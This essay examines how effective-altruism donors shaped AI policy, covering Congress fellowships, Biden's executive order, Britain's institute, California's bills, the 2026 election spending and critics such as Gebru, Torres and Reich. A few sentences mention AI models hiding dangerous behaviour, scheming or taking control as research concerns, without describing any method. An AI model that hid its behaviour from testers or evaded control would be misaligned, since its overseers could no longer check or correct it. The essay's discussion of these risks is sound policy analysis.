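Few people who work in Congress know much about AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains people who do and helps them find posts for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, government departments and think tanks. When Horizon was a year old, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. An office that takes a fellow gets an expert without paying a salary, which is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in government.

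Politico investigated these placements in October 2023 and found that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, as Lazzaro (2023) recounts in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with three other senators, each of whom had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, also had a fellow working in this area, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

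Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI researcher Deborah Raji objected to licensing in particular, saying that it "concentrates existing monopolies" because only a few companies could afford to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that his employer had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Both replies appear in The New American, a conservative magazine. Levine may well be right about the individual fellows, but a funder can affect which subjects Congress has experts on without choosing the fellows.

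The fellowships were cheap compared with ordinary lobbying. In 2022 five big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, put almost $69 million between them into federal lobbying, though that covered all the issues they lobbied on. Fellows also work inside the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

Jason Matheny's career shows how closely the think tanks are connected. He ran CSET, the Georgetown centre, then worked in the Biden White House, and in 2022 took over RAND, a much older and larger think tank. The next year Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on risks from advanced AI. Matheny also sat on Horizon's board, and until the end of 2023 he belonged to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to VentureBeat.

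Ben Buchanan also went from CSET to the White House, where he advised Biden on AI. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and to report their safety test results. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for that section. A RAND spokesperson disputed the extent of its role, describing its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key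 role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another reply, that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it finds.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, later demanded documents from RAND. In a partisan letter, he accused the Biden administration of planning to censor Americans. He also made mistakes, such as calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he made one claim anyone can check, that all six policy recommendations a senior RAND official gave Congress in September 2023 appeared in the order six weeks later.

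The match is good evidence that RAND contributed to Section 4, but it is weaker than it seems because RAND was advising the White House around the time its official testified. The official may have been recommending measures the White House had already decided on.

Others were also pushing for AI safeguards. In July 2023 the White House had persuaded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to promise outside testing of their models. Beyond its reporting rule for AI companies, much of Biden's October 2023 executive order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, issues that civil rights groups and unions had campaigned on. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the reporting rule lasted less than 15 months.

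### Britain's summit and institute

The movement's influence has lasted longer in Britain. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The government needed people who could test the models, and few of them worked outside AI companies. The taskforce put Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, on its advisory board and partnered with the Center for AI Safety and the team that later became METR. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety and the organisation that METR grew out of.

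Sunak had other encouragement too. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited him in May 2023, and days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also wanted Britain to lead in AI. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

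The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the Labour government that replaced Sunak's kept and renamed the AI Security Institute. Researchers funded by the movement probably affected what the institute studied and how quickly it could start. There is much less reason to think they caused Sunak to create it.

### California's two bills

A California bill was a clearer test, because the movement's allies and most of the industry took opposite sides. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and would have let the state sue those that didn't. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill with Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on corporate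 power and incomes. Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union also supported it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. Wiener wrote a weaker bill that drew on their report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it omits SB 1047's broad duty to prevent catastrophes. Movement-funded advocates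 had put the subject on the agenda and kept it there, but they lost when the industry fought them over a costly rule.

### Elections

The movement's first big attempt to elect a candidate failed badly. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at CSET and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon, campaigning on preventing pandemics. A political committee funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, an extraordinary amount for a first-time candidate in a House primary. Many local Democrats resented the money, and it became one of the main issues in the race. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat Flynn with about twice as many votes.

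AI companies and investors have since set up their own committees. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million and had raised $125 million by the time GZERO Media wrote about it. It copied a committee that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to help elect friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. It aims to block state rules on AI, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

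Public First was founded a few months later to counter it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to Public First's sister non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift that covers an organisation's other costs lets it put other donors' money towards elections.

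The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. With other pro-safety groups, the total reached $27 million, according to Fortune (2026). Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, beat Bores and told both companies he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

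Encode's Nathan Calvin pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin credited the backlash for Bores's rise to second place. That may be partly right, but the $19 million spent supporting Bores explains the rise at least as well.

In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) describes the main networks and how they did in November. By then, a third side, hostile to the industry but with few links to effective altruism, had joined in.

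| Network | Main donors | What it wants | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
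| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

By Gage's count, committees favouring safeguards or opposing the industry outspent those favouring the industry over the whole cycle, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left, partly because it had stayed out of most close races. It spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race, where the Republican it backed lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

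These results are weak evidence of what money can do. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans did well. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen accused some AI safety campaigners of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. He compared the campaigners to the supporters of Prohibition, some of whom were sincere believers and others bootleggers who stood to get rich from the law. The argument is that a large company can easily pay for licences, tests and lawyers, but a start-up can't. Open-source developers also worry that being held responsible for later misuse could stop them from releasing open models at all, because they can't recall a model once anyone can download it.

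Alexander replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He also noted that the company leaders now warning about AI had given the same warnings before they had companies.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the fear is a marketing trick. It doesn't fully answer Andreessen, who accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere, because a rule can favour big companies whatever its authors intended.

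OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which suggests that the bill would not have protected large companies from competition, as critics charged. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also one of the largest donors to the campaign against state regulation. The charge fits Anthropic somewhat better. It supported California's 2025 law, which requires much that Anthropic was already doing voluntarily and so adds little to its costs. But the law's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so if anything it favors start-ups.

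The people who allege capture have their own interests. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, including OpenAI, and those companies would save money if one light national law replaced the states' rules. Meta has given away the weights of its models for years. Executives at Cohere and AI21 Labs, who criticised the movement's fears in interviews with VentureBeat, compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and academics who need open models for research have raised similar concerns with no money at stake.

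### The White House attacks

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Trump called the danger a hoax and told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" that week. The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called groups linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in its online messages.

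A memo by one of Trump's political advisers then began to circulate in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from the movement.

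The memo is right that effective altruists paid for much of the early work on AI risk and that Dario Amodei joined them early. But he didn't found the movement, and effective altruism can't explain why Musk or most of the researchers in the 2024 survey are worried.

Trump's officials had several reasons to attack the movement. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that they feared losing ground to China, and that a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had driven up. Some also had a grievance against Anthropic, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military to give in. The movement, which is young, highly educated and 70% left-leaning, is also an easier target than the fear of AI, which is widespread. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed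 at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

Governments would probably have acted on AI without the movement, given the timing. CSET opened in 2019 and movement-funded researchers were advising officials well before 2022, but Biden's order, the British institute and Schumer's work on legislation all came within a year of ChatGPT. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials there were tracking AI's risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". At the time, Beall ran a company that sold AI testing to governments, though it had taken no philanthropic money.

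The Trump administration provides more evidence, since nobody thinks effective altruists have captured it. When Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, senior officials spent days in round-the-clock alarm over what that particular model might do, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). The example is imperfect because Anthropic, which built the model and raised the alarm, has its own roots in the movement.

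Voters also turned against the industry for reasons that had little to do with the movement's money. In November they voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, counted 136 races in which Democrats ran advertisements about holding the industry to account. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new ones were about the cost of living and political corruption, although some warned of AI's dangers.

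The money affected what the policies contained more than when they arrived. Governments alarmed by ChatGPT could have concentrated on jobs, copyright or fake news. But Section 4 of Biden's order and the British institute's tests dealt with dangerous capabilities in the most powerful models. Few people outside the AI companies and the movement's network had studied these capabilities in detail. Without the people who had, the first rules would probably have come a little later and contained less about catastrophic risks.

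## What do critics object to in the ideas and the power behind the funding?

Some critics would object to the movement's role in AI even if its money took nothing away from other work. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics, and argue that the same ideas drive companies to build dangerous AI. Other critics object that a handful of unelected rich people decide which threats to humanity researchers study. We learn little from the eugenics argument about what the donors are doing now. The objection to their power is much stronger, and they have only a partial answer to it.

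### Gebru's essay

Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she left after refusing to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned, according to TIME. She attacked effective altruism in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published the month FTX collapsed.

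Gebru argued that effective altruists think very powerful AI is probably inevitable, so they try to make it beneficial, which in practice means paying people to build it. OpenAI promised AI that would benefit all of humanity, then released GPT-3 and set off a race to build larger models. Companies dropped precautions to keep up with one another. OpenAI, for example, had restricted the sharing of realistic faces made by its image generator, but lifted the restriction after newer rivals such as Stability AI mocked such measures as "paternalistic".

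She also thought the money was steering researchers. The FTX Future Fund was sponsoring a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and offering $100,000 in awards for the best papers. She had not seen that amount in any other academic field. She preferred projects like Te Hiku Media's language technology for te reo Māori, which is licensed so that Māori benefit first from their own data.

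Gebru was right about Anthropic, which got most of its early money from donors linked to the movement, but she was less convincing about the AI race as a whole. Meta built the language model Galactica, one of her main examples, without the movement's help. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was more than thirty times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant.

### The seven ideologies

Torres belonged to the longtermist community for years before turning against it. When Torres and Gebru began writing a paper about the ideas behind advanced AI, they kept having to explain that the same people belonged to several movements. Torres said in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, that they invented the acronym TESCREAL to save space.

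| Ideology | Main idea, as Torres describes it |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human beings |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should learn to think as rationally as possible |
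| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously |

The paper appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's account of two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to change people within a single generation.

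Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley published the essay *Transhumanism* in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. According to Torres, someone who hopes to breed the best possible humans may well ask why they should stop at humans rather than go on to build a superior machine. Gebru said she became convinced the link was direct when she read Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 2007 book and also wrote a Cosmist manifesto.

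Their best example of the overlap is Nick Bostrom. He took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute at Oxford that shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. His first paper on existential risk defined it in transhumanist terms.

Gebru and Torres also point to shared donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. They estimate that these and other billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Grants for AI safety totaled well under $1 billion by then, so most of that money must have gone elsewhere, such as to commercial investments or other causes.

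Gebru and Torres conclude from this history that the ambition to create a superior being is why companies are building systems that are supposed to do everything. They argue that these systems use enormous resources and do the most harm to people who are already badly off, and that calling the project "safety" helps the companies avoid blame. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold the views behind this ambition.

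### Does the ancestry matter?

We can't tell from an idea's origin whether it is true or what people now use it for. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and two other eugenicists, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, developed many of the methods that researchers now use to show that software discriminates. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. Yet people don't generally regard fairness audits or nature reserves as eugenic projects.

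There is some evidence that the old attitudes have survived, which would make the ancestry matter more. In a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, when he learned that the email was about to resurface. Torres said that several leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is best known for his claims about race and intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos.

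This is a good reason to distrust some of the movement's thinkers on race and intelligence, but poor evidence about the purpose of the grants. Testing whether an AI model hides dangerous behaviour has no obvious use for a eugenicist. For most of its history the movement also spent far more on keeping children alive in poor countries than on AI, which would be an odd priority for people who shared Galton's aims.

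In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the TESCREAL argument. Brennan compares Silicon Valley's factions to Republicans and Democrats, who fight constantly but both believe in elections and free speech. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI is one of the most important technologies in history and that minds descended from ours could spread to the stars. An outsider may not notice these shared assumptions, and the acronym makes them easier to see.

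Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. The disagreements between the groups also have large practical consequences. For example, political committees backed by Andreessen and by Dario Amodei took opposite sides over Alex Bores's run for Congress, and a theory that puts both sides in one movement can't explain why they disagreed. Torres says the two camps differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone, which is itself a very big difference.

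Critics on the left also include James Hughes, who runs a think tank on emerging technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, who argue that the acronym encourages conspiracy theories. They want left-wing politics to have its own hopeful account of future technology, and were still making that case in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe belong to none of the seven groups. In 1951, six years before Huxley's essay, Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, did not come to his fears through effective altruism, and neither did most of the AI researchers who reported similar fears in the 2024 survey.

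It is also doubtful that ideology drives the race to build AGI today, since a company that could automate most office work would make a fortune whatever its founders believed. Gebru and Torres have a better case about ideology's role in starting the race. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders or early backers who moved in these circles, at a time when few ordinary investors took the goal of building AGI seriously.

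Perhaps the best argument in Gebru and Torres's paper doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for. If a company sells a system for every purpose, nobody can list all the situations in which it has to work, so nobody can test it completely. Many AI safety researchers would agree, since evaluators can check for particular dangerous abilities but can't show that a general system is safe in every use. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should instead build systems with a defined purpose. Brennan, who mostly answers Torres, doesn't address this argument.

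Torres also criticizes longtermist ethics. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* concedes that Bostrom holds unusual ethical views, but points out that later philosophers have restated longtermism so that it no longer depends on those views.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, asks who is left out when "safety" means preventing catastrophe. Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were humanity in general. They reason that if AI safety has inherited this habit, it will treat dangers to everyone as catastrophes and dangers to Black people as mere "bias".

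Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model identified 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

| What they counted | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Study draws on data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
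| Study audits an AI system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

The zero is less striking than it looks, because Silva and Oduro told the model to count research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. A typical study of racist chatbots therefore could not appear in the safety column. They acknowledge this and say their argument rests on measures that don't depend on the sorting, such as the vocabulary researchers use. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

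Some of those papers found that safety measures themselves can cause harm. Developers train filters to catch toxic language and chatbots to avoid it, and several studies found that such methods treat speakers of African American English unfairly. The researchers published this work as ethics, so a safety team that reads only safety papers may miss evidence that its own filter is hurting people. This is a practical reason to take Silva and Oduro seriously, even for someone who rejects Wynter's theory.

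They also checked AI companies' policies on when they would hold back a model. Most of these policies cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

Silva and Oduro infer that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake rather than on how severe it is. A simpler explanation is that it depends on how the harm occurs. California's 2025 law, for example, counts deaths and injuries only if they arise from a single incident. A hospital algorithm that gives too few Black patients extra care might harm thousands of them over ten years without causing such an incident. The law would also exclude slow harm to white patients. But discrimination usually works slowly, so the people who suffer it lose more under such a definition.

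The study is weaker as a criticism of the movement's donors. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with scheming, dangerous abilities, biological weapons or keeping AI systems under control, which are among the donors' main worries. Much of that research is published online rather than at conferences, so the study missed it. Many of the papers it counted probably came from machine learning researchers with no connection to effective altruism.

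### Who gave the donors the right to decide?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp studied human extinction themselves, at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that the movement's donors helped to fund. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they objected to how a small group had defined the subject. They argued that the field confused the question of how humanity might die out with the question of what kind of future it ought to want. The field's answer to the second question combined transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism, which few people in the world believe in.

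Cremer and Kemp thought this could be dangerous as well as unfair. Someone who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake may accept extreme measures to protect them. Bostrom, for instance, had discussed constant surveillance of everyone on Earth to stop anyone from using a civilisation-ending technology. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the risks separately from the ethics, recruit more varied colleagues and let the public judge their policy proposals.

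Cremer and Kemp later wrote that some senior researchers had urged them not to publish, partly because criticism might put off funders. They said they did not know whether this fear was justified. Even if it wasn't, mistakes in a field take longer to find when people hold back criticism to protect their grants.

The movement is unrepresentative. In its 2020 survey, 71% of respondents were men, 76% were white and 82% were 34 or younger. These figures may reflect the makeup of computing more than effective altruism itself, since men also earn roughly four in five computer science doctorates in North America. The respondents also don't control the money, and a representative movement could still depend on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna for more than half of the field's grants.

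Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made the general case against philanthropic power in *Just Giving* (2018). A company that ignores its customers fails, and a politician who ignores voters loses office, but a foundation can ignore everyone and keep operating. Taxpayers also help fund foundations, because in the United States someone who gives away shares that have risen in value owes no capital gains tax on them and can usually deduct the gift from their taxable income.

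This is a fair description of AI safety. When Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding research on whether AI systems might be conscious, people who thought the question important could not vote against the decision or appeal it, and had to find another rich donor.

Some critics think the donors' ideas are just a cover. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, a 2022 opinion piece reposted by GISME, a Georgetown University institute, called longtermism a "powerful rhetorical device" that lets technology billionaires spend money on pet projects while appearing scientific. This fits Sam Bankman-Fried better than Moskovitz, who gave large sums to malaria charities before he gave much to AI. The philosopher Wenar (2024) has a more plausible account, in which a few philosophers captured some billionaires, who then captured the philosophers. This can happen even if both sides are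 sincere, because the donors hear from experts they pay, and those experts know what the donors find convincing.

### Philanthropy for unpopular causes

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, offered a defence in his interview with Smith. He thinks philanthropy should pay for things that markets and majorities both neglect. There may be a strong ethical case for helping people in other countries, or farmed animals, but neither group can vote in American elections or pay for what it needs. Berger said Coefficient first funded AI safety when most people found the worry weird. He admits that seeming weird has drawbacks, but thinks it is healthy for a foundation to take on such causes.

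Reich agrees with much of this. He argues that foundations can justify their privileges by running long, risky experiments that a government facing an election would avoid. His argument has mostly held for AI. Public research agencies showed little interest in AI safety for years, so a strictly democratic process would have produced very little of the early research.

But Reich's defence applies to experiments, and he expects the public to decide which to adopt. A research grant leaves that decision open, because governments can ignore the results. Paying for experts in Senate offices or for election campaigns affects the decision itself. Individual donors, rather than Coefficient, paid for most of the campaigning. Their opponents in the AI industry also paid for campaigns, and Berger's argument does not justify either side's spending.

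His defence also weakens as the cause becomes popular. Most Americans now share the worry, so AI safety is no longer a cause that only an eccentric donor would support. Governments could pay for much more of the work, but private money is growing much faster. Smith reports an estimate that share sales at the two big AI companies could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger said that spending a tenth of that each year would still amount to less than 10% of American giving. That tenth would also be about twenty times what all the known funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, so even a small part of it could outweigh the field's other funding.

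Donors could consult the public without waiting for governments. Most people may know little about how AI systems fail, but they know as well as any billionaire which losses they would find hardest to bear. GiveWell did something similar for global health in 2019, when it helped set its priorities using a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya on how they would weigh saving lives against raising incomes. The largest AI safety funders could ask a random sample of citizens which dangers they most want researchers to study, and publish their reasons whenever they disagree with the answer.

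## Does concern about catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers believe that warnings about extinction draw attention, money, talent and regulation away from the harms AI does now. This distraction argument looks mostly wrong about the public, who still worry about bias and lost jobs after reading that AI might kill everyone. It is stronger about governments, which can only discuss so much at once. There is little sign that AI safety took its money or researchers from AI ethics, though the evidence on both is thin.

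### The argument at its strongest

The argument spread in 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that experts had been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now". In June the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

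Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by four AI researchers, argued that people and institutions can attend to only a few things, and that people copy one another in deciding what matters. On this view, a frightening story about the future can crowd out duller problems even if everyone agrees that those problems are real.

Technology companies may also benefit from warnings about catastrophe. Nature's editors, whom the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes in *Big bang, low bar*, wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Warning about superintelligence makes a company look responsible without requiring it to fix anything yet, as an accusation of selling a biased product would. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors'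 further complaints that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a related argument in Scientific American that policy should rest on sound research, and that too much AI research came from companies or from academics with heavy industry funding.

Joy Buolamwini, who studied commercial face-analysis software, said in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical harms shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. Timnit Gebru, whose TESCREAL argument traces the origins of these ideas, has also called the talk of extinction a diversion. She notes that some of the people warning about AI are investing heavily in it.

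This criticism assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, which is a factual claim. It could be right even if catastrophe is possible and the people who fear it are sincere. The assumption combines four separate claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| What concern about catastrophe is supposed to take away | What would support the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear warnings of extinction worry less about present harms than similar people who don't |
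| Researchers | People leave AI ethics for AI safety, or newcomers choose safety who would otherwise have chosen ethics |
| Money | Funders cut or reject AI ethics projects in order to pay for AI safety |
| Regulation | Governments drop, weaken or delay rules on present harms when they take up catastrophe |

Whether AI safety has taken attention from AI ethics depends on how much attention AI ethics would have received otherwise. Growth in AI safety doesn't prove that AI ethics has lost anything. Even if AI ethics has grown too, it might have grown faster without AI safety.

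### Do warnings of extinction change what the public worries about?

The public is the easiest of the four to study, because researchers can show warnings to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did this, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

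Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, while a fourth group read none. One group read that AI might destroy humanity, another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third read about the benefits of AI. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

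The headlines warning of catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the same headlines should also have lowered the ratings for present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
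|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| They will happen within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the first effect in the table, +0.18, is clearly distinguishable from chance. It shows that extinction headlines made people slightly *more* worried about what AI can do now.

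Only the −0.42 result favours the distraction argument. It came from the second experiment and just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect, but it wasn't an exact repeat: it had no British participants, and everyone rated every outcome rather than one from each category. A small effect on how much present harms seem to matter is still possible.

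A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants didn't have to choose between dangers. They could rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which to put on the front page. Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, so we can infer little about the effect of hearing such warnings for years. And because the first experiment took place in February 2024, participants who saw no headlines had probably already heard a lot about extinction.

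The paper's title is slightly too strong. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Participants considered present harms far more likely than existential ones, though that may have changed now that the fear that AI will destroy humanity has become widespread.

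Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, had tried a weaker test in 2023, looking at interest in AI ethics after extinction risk from AI became news that spring. Google searches for most of the field's topics, researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and prominent critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster than before. But interest in everything to do with AI was rising after ChatGPT's release. When Grunewald tried to adjust for this statistically, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. One exception was copyright, which people searched for somewhat less when they searched more for existential risk. These figures make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest loss.

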